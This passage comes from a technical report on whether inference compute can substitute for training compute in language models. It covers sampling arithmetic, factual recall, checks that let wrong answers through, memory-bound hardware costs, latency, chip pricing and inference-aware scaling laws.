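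*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found the opposite on MMLU-Pro, a later version of MMLU. The team gave an 8-billion-parameter model several ways to use more compute, including debates between copies of the model, voting and self-correction. All of them scored below 53%, while a 70-billion-parameter model using ordinary chain of thought scored higher. The team suggests the result depends on how strong the models are and on quantization, which stores parameters with fewer digits to save memory. The test may also matter, because many of its questions require knowledge that extra reasoning cannot supply.

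Results on geography tasks fall in between. In *GeoBenchLLM* (2026), Qwen3-8B with thinking mode on beat OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on five of ten datasets that test reasoning and application, scoring 62% against 57% on one of them. The larger model was much further ahead on questions of knowledge. The team had set gpt-oss-120b to think only briefly, so this comparison again limits the large model's inference compute. By the 2N rule, gpt-oss-120b also takes less compute per token than Qwen3-8B, because it is a mixture of experts that uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token.

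A model can also use more inference compute without writing more tokens. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) tested Ouro, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes each token through the same layers four times. After further training, Ouro solved 26.7% of the problems in AIME 2026, while a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none and a 4-billion-parameter one solved 3.3%. Per token, Ouro used 6.75 times as much compute as the smaller Qwen3 model and 2.63 times as much as the larger. The larger Qwen3 model could therefore have attempted each problem twice with the compute Ouro used for one attempt, if their answers were equally long. A second attempt would probably not have closed the gap, but the models were trained differently, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the extra passes.

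## Experiments that vary the kind of task

In the matched-compute experiments, whether training or inference compute helped more depended on the task. Snell's difficulty bins explain part of this variation, because a model needs many attempts at a question it seldom gets right. The result also depends on whether the answer requires stored facts and whether anyone can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

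### How many attempts a rare success takes

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the number of attempts that gives an even chance of at least one success is

k = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 0.69 / p

The table adds the compute this takes with the 10-billion-parameter example model and answers of 1,000 tokens.

| Chance per attempt | Attempts for an even chance | FLOP |
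|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1% | 69 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 0.1% | 693 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| One in a million | 693,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Zero | no number is enough | – |

If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, answering fewer than 900 questions takes as much compute as training the model did. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so the chance is rarely exactly zero. But if a proof needs an idea that the model never learned, the chance may be so small that no compute budget makes a difference.

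The amount of inference compute needed to make up for less training depends on how much training changes p, the chance that one attempt succeeds. A Chinchilla-optimal model trained with a tenth of the compute is smaller and uses about 3.2 times less compute per attempt. Suppose the larger model succeeds 1% of the time. If the smaller one succeeds 0.5% of the time, it needs twice as many attempts but still uses less inference compute. If it succeeds 0.1% of the time, it needs about three times as much inference compute as the larger model, and at 0.001% it needs about 300 times as much.

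A real test mixes questions with very different values of p, so the average failure rate often falls only as a power of k, as in Levi's theory. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found that a long tail of very hard questions caused this pattern when Pythia models attempted 128 MATH problems. In the 2024 experiments of Brown and colleagues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of the bugs in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt each and 56% with 250. If every bug had had the same 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt, five attempts would have fixed 58%.

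*Give Up to Get More* (2026) reports that wrong answers were longer than right ones in every workload it examined, and that outputs were longer for questions with lower success rates. A system that stops early on questions it is unlikely to solve therefore saves more compute than the number of attempts it cuts short would suggest.

### Questions of fact

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested whether longer reasoning helps language models answer questions that depend on knowing facts rather than working them out. They gave three sets of questions to 14 reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, without access to search. SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric ask for single facts, while FRAMES questions require combining several, as in "What Pink Floyd album came out the year Pablo Picasso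 died?" They lengthened the reasoning through the models' own settings or, for open models, by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop.

For most models, longer reasoning didn't consistently raise accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini produced more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in its scores. GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort but didn't improve further at high effort. Gemini 2.5 improved by over 6 points on SimpleQA as its budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, mainly because the smallest budget had cut its reasoning short.

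Longer reasoning often produced more false answers, or hallucinations. On SimpleQA, their share rose by over 15 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and by 25 for gpt-oss-20b. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new false answers were to questions that the model had declined to answer at low effort. Its reasoning would start with a tentative guess, add made-up supporting details and end with a confident answer. Voting over 15 samples reduced false answers, mostly because the models declined to answer more often, but it barely raised accuracy for most of them.

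Switching reasoning on at all made much more difference than lengthening it.

| Accuracy (%) | SimpleQA, off | SimpleQA, on | FRAMES, off | FRAMES, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 41.4 | 14.6 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 | 22.4 | 16.9 | 32.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 | 25.9 | 50.4 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 17.0 |

For GPT-5, "off" means minimal reasoning. GPT-5 improved on SimpleQA using only about 480 reasoning tokens per question. Attempting more questions explains only part of this gain, because the share it got right among those it attempted also rose, from 45% to 74%. The small Qwen3 model gained only on FRAMES, where it could combine facts it already had.

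Zhao and colleagues explain the plateau with a bound from information theory. If a question has m equally likely answers and the trained model holds I bits of information about the right one, then

accuracy ≤ (I + 1) / log₂ m

A date of birth within a known century has about 36,500 possible values, or 15.2 bits. If the model's parameters contain 2 bits of information about the date, enough to narrow it to the right quarter-century, accuracy can't exceed 3/15.2, or 20%. This bound is very loose, since the best guess would be right about once in 9,000 tries, but it doesn't depend on the length of the reasoning. Repeated sampling doesn't overcome the bound either, because although some 25,000 random guesses would have an even chance of including the right date, the model couldn't identify it.

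### Facts that a model stores but fails to recall

Two studies from 2026 show that models hold many facts they can't readily produce, so the bound applies to fewer questions than it might seem. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it, without reasoning, when shown the passage preceding it. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four differently worded questions about it, two of them in reverse (asking for the subject instead of the object). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% without reasoning. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled. The difficulty with these facts was retrieving them from memory, which inference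 compute can help with. Wikipedia is a favourable case, though, because developers are likely to train models on it.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied how reasoning helps with questions that don't require step-by-step reasoning. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler, so part of the benefit comes from the extra computation alone. Accuracy peaked at about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined, which fits the plateau that Zhao and colleagues found. The rest of the benefit came mainly from related facts that the model wrote down before answering. When some of those facts were false, the final answer was more likely to be false.

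Developers can also train models to recall facts better. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that telling gpt-oss-20b to think step by step raised recall by about one point on two sets of trivia questions, but did not improve its mathematics results. Models trained to reason about mathematics and code evidently don't use reasoning to recall facts as well as they could, and reinforcement learning on factual questions improved their recall.

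Recall of obscure facts depends more on a model's size than on reasoning. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity and used them to test 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 points to the score. In 30 models tested with and without reasoning, reasoning added 2.3 points on average and nothing on the rarest facts. Increasing parameters by about 40% would give the same average gain, and would take roughly twice the training compute under the Chinchilla rule.

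Li also found almost no improvement in factual recall over time among models of the same size, whereas scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, rose by about 2 points a month. Better training methods have let small models improve in reasoning but not in factual recall. Some of the link between size and recall arises because Li excluded any question that a larger reference model missed and a smaller one answered. But SimpleQA, which had no such filter, shows a similar pattern in the ten models with published scores.

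### How many facts a parameter holds

Researchers measure storage directly by training models on invented facts, which a model can't infer from other training data. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) used biographies of fictional people, with random birth dates, cities, universities, subjects and employers. Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100.

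At 2 bits per parameter, the 10-billion-parameter example model could store 20 billion bits. One such biography contains about 48 bits, excluding the name, so the model could store about 400 million of them. But at about 75 tokens per biography, 200 billion training tokens would show the model only 2.7 million biographies 1,000 times each, which would fill less than 1% of its capacity. The model would store even less from ordinary text. When seven eighths of the training tokens were useless, the amount of useful information that models stored at 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20, though labelling the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two.

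The figure of 2 bits depends on the method.

- Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured about 3.6 bits per parameter on random data.
- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed a similar procedure with another family of models and found 0.78.
- Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, question whether storage is proportional to size at all.

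Basareh and colleagues carefully tuned tiny one-layer models, showed them each fact up to 40,000 times, and found that the width needed to memorize N facts grew only as the logarithm of N. Their largest set had 49,920 facts, and their parameter count excludes the table of token representations, which grew with the number of facts. The result suggests that ordinary training uses a model's capacity poorly, but it doesn't yet give developers a cheaper way to store facts.

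A mixture-of-experts model can also store facts in parameters that a given token doesn't use. Allen-Zhu and Li found that such models lost only a factor of 1.3 in capacity to store facts while using 8.8% of their parameters at a time. Consistent with this, Li's measurements on released models showed that total parameters predicted factual scores better than active parameters did. A developer can therefore add knowledge without a matching rise in FLOP per token, as long as there is enough memory to hold the parameters.

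### Knowledge favours size and code favours data

The best way to divide training compute between model size and data also depends on the task. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. They measured the probability that each model assigned to the correct answer on 19 datasets. Compared with the usual loss-based rule for the same budget, the best model for factual questions was larger and trained on less text, while the best model for programming, which stood in for reasoning, was smaller and trained on more text.

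This could have come from the mix of training data, which was 58% fact-rich data and 20% code, so the team varied both shares at the smallest budget. Raising either share increased the best model size for that skill, but with equal shares, the best size was still larger for factual questions than for code. The team suggested that this is because facts compress less well than code. At the smallest budget, the best model size varied by more than 30% depending on which text was used to measure loss. The difference shrank at larger budgets but still exceeded 10% at the three largest.

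Overtraining a small model to save inference compute therefore loses little programming ability, but it is a worse trade-off for a product that has to answer factual questions from memory.

### Retrieval as a third place to keep knowledge

Retrieval lets a model use facts that aren't stored in its parameters. When a question arrives, the system searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the model's input. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) recommended retrieval after finding that the number of facts a model could memorize grew only in proportion to its size, which makes storing all public facts impractical.

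In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how far retrieval can replace training. They trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens, then let each one consult five passages per question from a separate collection of up to 20 billion tokens. A collection with only one token per model parameter typically gave 91% of the largest gain observed. Retrieval became an efficient substitute once a model had trained on about five tokens per parameter. Beyond that point, adding one token to the collection reduced the loss as much as training on several more tokens, largely because further training was by then improving the model less.

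Retrieved passages helped even when the model had already trained on them. For the three largest models, these passages gave 72% to 92% of the gain that new passages gave, so retrieval was mostly making up for poor recall. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (Fang, Voice and colleagues, 2025) found that, on MMLU, retrieving from the training data helped as much as using about five times the training compute.

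Retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer most in small models, but it raised accuracy on multiple-choice tests most in larger ones, which were better at using the passages to reject wrong options. The comparison by Singh and colleagues counts tokens instead of FLOP. If the five passages have 200 tokens each, reading them takes the example model 2 × 10¹³ FLOP, as much as writing a 1,000-token answer.

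Retrieval can also make longer reasoning worthwhile. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of obscure facts that a researcher would have to piece together from several documents. With a search tool, more inference compute raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and halved the share of false answers. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of false answers by over 10 percentage points. The claim that reasoning doesn't help with factual questions therefore holds only for a model working from memory.

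### When the check makes mistakes

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied what happens when a check sometimes accepts wrong answers. They had models write programs for HumanEval and MBPP until one passed the benchmark's own tests, then graded that program with a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the benchmark's tests but failed the hidden ones, for instance because the programs mishandled an empty list.

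This limits a system's accuracy even with unlimited attempts, when its accuracy on a question is the share of accepted answers that are correct. For some weak models, this limit was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt, so they could not have matched it with any amount of sampling.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses the same problem mathematically. Suppose the check accepts a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, and the system picks at random among the accepted answers. Then each attempt yields an accepted answer with probability s = t·p + f·(1 − p), and

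success after k attempts = (t·p / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^k]

The second factor approaches 1 as k grows, which leaves the ceiling t·p/s. The table assumes that the check always accepts correct answers.

| Chance per attempt | Ceiling if 1% of wrong answers pass | Ceiling if 0.01% pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 91% |
| One in a million | 0.01% | 1% |

A check that is good enough for easy questions can be useless for hard ones. If only one answer in a thousand is correct, searching for it helps only if the check wrongly accepts far fewer than one answer in a thousand. Wrong acceptances matter less with few attempts, because they lower the success rate by at most the number of attempts times the rate of wrong acceptances. With ten attempts and a rate of 0.1%, the loss is at most one percentage point. Running the same check again on the same answer helps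 little, because it is likely to repeat its mistake.

Wrong answers can also do harm. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed the tests. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though the calculation treated compute as free. The first few attempts solve the easy problems, and most programs that pass later are wrong answers to hard ones. With a penalty of c, submitting a program that passes is worthwhile only if its chance of being correct exceeds c/(1 + c), or 80% when the penalty is 4.

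That experiment used old models, and a stronger model raises the ceiling by raising p. The effect also came largely from a subset of problems with poor tests. But the ceiling follows from arithmetic, so better models still have one.

Formal proof avoids the ceiling because a proof checker confirms every step by fixed rules, so f is zero and any proof it accepts establishes the statement as written. Wrongly rejecting correct answers is a smaller problem. When successes are rare, a check that rejects half of the correct answers only doubles the number of attempts needed. With an exact check, only p and the budget limit the number of attempts.

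### Predicting how a new task will behave

A developer can estimate most of this from a small trial, by drawing a few hundred answers to some typical questions and grading them by hand or with an answer key. If 300 attempts at a question all fail, the chance of success per attempt is probably below 1%, so an even chance of at least one success would take at least 69 attempts, and perhaps millions. Repeating the trial with a larger model shows how quickly training raises the chance of success per attempt.

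Next, the developer can give the model a document that contains the facts it needs. If accuracy jumps, the model lacked the knowledge or couldn't recall it. Letting the model reason briefly without the document helps to distinguish the two. If reasoning helps, the facts are probably in the parameters, and a moderate amount of inference compute will recover some of them. If it doesn't, the developer has to choose between retrieval and a larger model. If accuracy stays low even with the document, the model is struggling with the reasoning, and longer chains of thought and more attempts are more likely to help.

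The last step is to grade a sample of the answers that the automatic check accepts, separately for easy and hard questions. The share of accepted answers that are correct on the hard questions is the highest accuracy that repeated sampling can reach on them.

Inference compute is useful for a formal proof that a model completes once in 1,000 attempts, since about 700 attempts give an even chance of success and the checker identifies a correct proof. If a model writes a correct program at the same rate, but the tests also pass 1% of wrong programs, only about 9% of the programs that pass will be correct, so better tests should come before more samples. A search engine is likely to help more with finding the founding year of a small museum than a longer chain of thought or a model several times the size.

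## Hardware cost models: why equal FLOP is not equal cost

Two systems that use the same number of FLOP can need very different amounts of chip time, which is what a developer pays for. A processor can only do arithmetic on numbers that have reached it from memory, and when a language model writes a long answer, moving the numbers usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Matched-compute experiments leave out this difference because they count every FLOP as equally expensive.

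### Weights, caches and memory traffic

To write a token, a chip has to move the model's parameters from memory to its arithmetic units. At the usual 2 bytes per parameter, the 10-billion-parameter example model fills 20 GB. Nvidia's B200 chip has 180 GB of memory and reads 8 terabytes a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, so reading the parameters takes 2.5 milliseconds. The chip can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second on 2-byte numbers, a quarter of the speed SemiAnalysis lists for half-byte numbers. In 2.5 milliseconds, it could do the arithmetic for about 280 tokens. If it served one user at a time, its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

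Operators avoid this waste by batching. The chip reads each weight once and uses it to compute the next token of many users' answers.

The KV cache can't be shared in this way. It holds two lists of numbers per layer for every token so far, called keys and values, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. Ordinary attention reads all of them for each new token. Users have different texts, so the chip has to read each user's cache separately, and each cache grows with every token.

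Qwen3-8B is an open model from Alibaba with 16 GB of weights. Its cache takes 4.5 GB for 32,000 tokens and about 0.14 GB for 1,000. If every user has 1,000 tokens of text, one B200 can serve 1,000 users together and give each a new token about every 19 milliseconds. If every user has 32,000 tokens, only 36 caches fit in memory, and each user gets a new token every 22 milliseconds. The chip then generates about 30 times fewer tokens per second, although the 2N rule gives the same FLOP per token in both cases. Arithmetic takes up less than 3% of those 22 milliseconds.

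### The Kinetics cost formula

Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, built a cost model that includes this traffic. It converts memory reads into FLOP by asking how much arithmetic the chip could have done in the same time. With N parameters, k attempts at a question of Q tokens, and answers of L tokens each,

cost = 2NkL + 2rkDQL + rkDL² + 2HDQL + HkDL²

D is how many numbers the cache stores per token, and r is how many parts of the attention mechanism use each stored number. H is how many FLOP the chip can perform in the time it takes to read one byte, about 280 for the B200 at the speeds above.

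The first term is the familiar 2N per token. The next two are the arithmetic for attention over the question and over the answer so far. The fourth is for reading the question's cache, and it has no k because all the attempts can share one copy. The last is for reading each answer's own cache. It contains L² because each new token requires rereading all the earlier ones in the answer, 99 for the hundredth token and 999 for the thousandth, so doubling the length of an answer quadruples this term. The formula leaves out weight reads, on the assumption that a large batch shares them.

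The table shows the formula's results for the smallest and largest models in the study when each generates one answer of about 32,000 tokens to a short question.

| Cost in FLOP or their equivalent | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with the parameters | 3.9 × 10¹³ | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Arithmetic of attention | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Reading the cache | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | 4.0 × 10¹⁶ |
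| Total | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | 4.3 × 10¹⁶ |

The large model costs 53 times as much as the small one by the 2N rule, but only about two and a half times as much when memory traffic is included. Attention costs about 440 times as much as the parameter arithmetic in the small model and 19 times as much in the large one. Sadhukhan and colleagues give a range of 10 to 1,000 times for answers longer than 4,096 tokens. Almost all of the attention cost comes from reading the cache. In FLOP alone, attention would be about three times the parameter arithmetic in the small model and half of it in the large one.

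The gap between the two models narrows because caches grow much more slowly than parameter counts. Doubling the parameters multiplies cache size by only 1.18 in the Qwen3 family, 1.27 in Llama 3 and 1.46 in Qwen2.5. For 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-0.6B needs 3.5 GB of cache, nearly three times its 1.2 GB of weights. Qwen3-32B needs 8 GB, an eighth of its roughly 64 GB of weights.

### Model size first, then longer answers

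Sadhukhan and colleagues then used the formula to compare Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions and on 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. In one set of tests, they varied the maximum length of a single chain of thought. In the other, each model made repeated attempts of up to 32,768 tokens, and they measured pass@k.

When the team counted only FLOP, every model size was the best choice at some budget. With memory traffic included, the 14-billion-parameter model beat the 4- and 8-billion ones on AIME 2024 even at accuracies below 40%, and the smallest model was the best choice only where accuracy was negligible. Chains of more than 10,000 tokens were worthwhile only for the 14- and 32-billion models. With a smaller model, it was better to switch to a larger one than to lengthen the answer. Similarly, extra compute helped more when used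 for repeated attempts than for a larger model only once the model had at least 14 billion parameters. Choosing by both FLOP and memory traffic, instead of FLOP alone, cut the resources needed for a given accuracy by up to a factor of three.

By the 2N rule, an 8,000-token answer from the 14-billion-parameter model uses as much compute as 28,000 tokens from the 4-billion-parameter one, enough for the smaller model to finish most problems. When reading the cache dominates the cost, the same budget allows the smaller model only about 9,000 tokens, so small models lose their advantage.

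The correction is much smaller for the short answers in the 2024 experiments. For a 1,000-token answer from Qwen3-8B, the formula puts the cost of attention at only about 1.3 times that of the parameter arithmetic. Those experiments therefore understated the cost of small models, but by far less than a FLOP comparison of long reasoning would. The correction is also smaller for repeated sampling than for one long chain, because dividing 32,000 tokens into 32 attempts of 1,000 leaves the formula's first term unchanged and makes the last term 32 times smaller.

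*Kinetics* compares existing models, and its formula leaves out training compute. Larger models take more compute to train, so a smaller one could still be the better choice for a developer who expects little use. Studies of how to train a model for repeated sampling also recommend smaller models.

### What moves the threshold

The threshold of 14 billion parameters applies to one family of models. Among the Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, the threshold was 7 billion. The distilled 7-billion model needs 1.75 GB of cache for 32,000 tokens, while the 14-billion one needs 6 GB, over three times as much for twice the parameters. The design of the cache therefore matters as much as the size of the model.

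Batch size also affects cost. The next table shows how much memory the chip must read for each token when every user has 32,000 tokens of text.

| Users sharing each reading of the weights | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 GB | 72 GB | 15 |
| 14 | 3.6 GB | 12.6 GB | 3.5 |
| 4,000 | 3.5 GB | 8.0 GB | 2.3 |

At most fourteen such users fit on one B200 with the larger model. The first row applies to someone running a model on a laptop, where the weights dominate and a small model is much cheaper. Sadhukhan and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their conclusions to large cloud services. The middle row suggests that a service with few chips also pays more for a large model than the formula implies.

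Sparse attention has the largest effect. For each new token, the model attends to only a fixed number of earlier tokens, chosen for their relevance, so the resources needed for a long answer grow with its length L instead of L². With an idealized method that always finds the most relevant tokens with no overhead, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by up to 60 percentage points at small budgets and about 5 at large ones. Small models also became good choices again over a wider range of budgets.

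A practical version groups the cache into blocks, keeps an average of the keys in each, and reads only the blocks whose average best matches the current token. It matched the accuracy of full attention with 8.6 times fewer resources. Reading only the most recent tokens worked badly, so the choice of tokens matters. From timings of single layers, the team estimated that the practical version would raise output on machines with eight H200 chips by 11 to 26 times, with the largest gain for the smallest model. Even with Qwen3-0.6B, the complete caches for 2,048 users with 32,000 tokens each would take about six times the memory of such a machine, so a real service would use smaller batches.

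Another reply is to shrink the cache, as DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention does by storing keys and values in compressed form. Sadhukhan and colleagues answer that compression reduces cache reads by a constant factor, but they still grow with L², and the arithmetic of attention isn't reduced. They add that mixture-of-experts models cut the parameter arithmetic by a factor of 10 to 20, which makes attention a larger share of what remains. Both points are right about very long answers, but at any particular length, a cache several times smaller can still make a small model competitive again, as the distilled 7-billion-parameter model shows.

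### Dividing a fixed amount of memory

Memory is also limited, so a developer has to divide it between weights and cache. Quantization can shrink the weights, so an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up about as much memory as a 4-billion-parameter model at 8 bits.

*Not All Bits Are Equal* (2025) tested 1,700 such combinations on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. Earlier work had found that, for models that answer without long reasoning, 4-bit weights were the best use of memory at every model size. This did not hold for reasoning models, whose caches can take up more memory than their weights. For models with less than about 4 GB of weights (equivalent to 4 billion parameters at 8 bits), extra memory improved accuracy more when used for weights than for longer answers. For larger models, the reverse was true. In mathematics, 8- or 16-bit weights used memory better than 4-bit ones.

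This supports the recommendation in *Kinetics* to increase model size first and answer length afterwards. The threshold here is much lower than the 14 billion parameters in *Kinetics*, which take 28 GB at 16 bits, but this study measures what fits in memory, while *Kinetics* measures how much data has to move. A phone or a single graphics card is likely to be limited by memory capacity, while most of a busy data centre's cost comes from moving data.

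### Latency

Extra inference compute also adds delay, and how much depends on whether the work runs in sequence or in parallel. A model must finish each token before starting the next, but it can generate separate attempts at the same time.

The system with a tenth of the example model's training compute had 3.2 billion parameters and wrote 32,000 tokens per question. One B200 takes 0.8 milliseconds to read its 6.4 GB of weights, so a single chain of 32,000 tokens takes at least 26 seconds. Running 32 parallel attempts of 1,000 tokens each takes at least 0.8 seconds. The 10-billion-parameter model needs at least 2.5 seconds for its one answer. The smaller system can therefore be ten times slower or three times faster than the larger model, depending on how it generates the same 32,000 tokens. However, the long chain may be the only method that works on tasks where each step builds on the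 last.

An operator can speed up a single chain by splitting the weights across several chips that read their shares at the same time. The chips then have to exchange results in every layer, and the delay of each exchange limits the gain. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models this choice, including limits on arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and network delay. It searches over batch sizes and ways of splitting the work to find the highest speed at each cost per token. The result is a curve of speed against cost for each language model, so the cost per token depends on the speed the operator chooses.

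The measured curve can be steep. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports results that the benchmarking consortium MLCommons published in November 2026 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 platform.

| Requests at once | Tokens per second, all users | Tokens per second, each user | Wait for the first token (90% of requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804 | 161 | up to 0.2 seconds |
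| 1,536 | 48,929 | 32 | up to 9.2 seconds |

If both runs used the same number of chips, a token costs 61 times as much at the fast setting as at the slow one. A chain of 32,000 tokens would take more than three minutes at the fast setting and about 17 minutes at the slow one. Overnight jobs can use the slower, cheaper setting, so inference compute is a better substitute for training compute when nobody is waiting for the result.

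### Measuring chips by the inference they can do

A chip's peak FLOP per second is a poor measure of its capacity to serve a model, because memory and communication limit the speed. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), Jason Li of Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and the links between chips. It rates chips relative to Nvidia's GB300.

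Nexithon Technologies reports that for agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out with tools), the index puts a GB300 at roughly 25 times the capacity of an H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023. The GB300's peak speed on 8-bit numbers is only 2.5 times higher. Because of their links alone, chips of this generation in groups of 72 have about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of nearly identical chips in groups of eight.

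These are modelled capacities for one kind of workload, and short chats would probably show a smaller gain because they need little cache. The figures also exclude chip prices, but they imply that newer hardware has made long inference cheaper much faster than it has made arithmetic cheaper. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales data and found that capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6 times over the same period. This change makes it more attractive to replace training with inference, but an exchange rate in FLOP would have missed it.

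Li and Bye (2026) report in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use, limits how many of these chips the industry can make.

### From FLOP to money

The basic conversion is

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilization) × price per second of chip time

where utilization is the share of the chip's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. Training achieves high utilization because the text already exists. The chip can process thousands of tokens at once for each reading of the weights, and the run continues day and night. Reading a user's question works in the same way, but writing the answer goes token by token. A service also needs spare chips for busy hours.

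Suppose a B200 costs $4 an hour and the example model trains at 40% utilization but runs inference at 10%. Training it takes about 3,700 chip-hours, or $15,000. Serving 600 million answers of 1,000 tokens takes the same number of FLOP but costs $59,000. The lightly trained system with ten times the inference compute used fewer total FLOP up to 60 million answers, but it is cheaper only up to 15 million. If it spends its extra compute on long chains, its utilization falls further, which lowers the 15 million limit.

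Software can recover some of this. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius, which ran 512 coding sessions at once on eight chips. Without extra storage, the system spent 60% of its prompt-reading work on text it had already processed and then dropped from memory. Keeping the old caches on a shared drive raised output per chip-hour by a factor of 3.7. WEKA sells such storage, but the test shows that the cost of a token can change substantially with the same model and chips.

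Training and inference also increasingly run on different hardware. *AI推理芯片市场碎片化* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 虎嗅网, reports that Google designed one version of its eighth-generation chip for training (TPU 8t) and another for inference (TPU 8i). Some systems also split inference, using one kind of chip to read the prompt and another to generate the answer. Each kind of work then has its own price per FLOP, and a developer who has bought the chips can't freely move budget from one kind to another.

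The timing of payment also differs, because a developer pays for training before release and for inference over the months or years that follow. If the cost of running a given model halved each year, two years of steady use would cost a quarter less than at first-year prices. Falling costs favour a plan with less training and more inference, as does the chance that few people will use the model.

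A model's useful life may be short. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. Much of that decline comes from new models, so the owner of an old model can't rely on it to make that model cheaper to run. Users are likely to switch to the newer models, leaving fewer queries over which to spread the old model's training cost.

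Market prices fit this distinction. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracked the posted prices of 3,208 models. The price of the same model fell by only about 10% a year, while the quality-adjusted price fell by about half. The second figure is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks, and posted prices include profit margins, so neither figure measures cost directly. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models used more tokens as each token became cheaper.

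## Scaling laws that count how much a model will be used

A model's size largely determines how much compute it takes to serve each token, and the developer has to choose that size before training starts. The Chinchilla rule doesn't account for this compute, but several newer scaling laws do. Under these laws, a developer who expects to serve more tokens should train a smaller model on more text.

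### The lowest total for a given quality

Hoffmann and colleagues fixed a training budget and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana and colleagues reversed the problem. They fixed the loss at a target ℓ and looked for the model that reaches it with the least compute over its whole life:

minimize 6ND + 2NT, subject to E + A/N^α + B/D^β = ℓ

Here T is the number of lifetime tokens.

If nobody uses the model, T is zero and the answer is the Chinchilla-optimal model, for which α·A/N^α equals β·B/D^β. With users, the condition becomes

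α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β × (1 + T/(3D))

An extra parameter takes 6D FLOP during training and another 2T during inference, so counting inference multiplies the compute it requires by 1 + T/(3D). An extra training token still takes 6N FLOP. The developer should therefore use fewer parameters and make up for the lost quality by training on more text. Sardana and colleagues proved that no general formula gives the best N and D directly, so they found them numerically.

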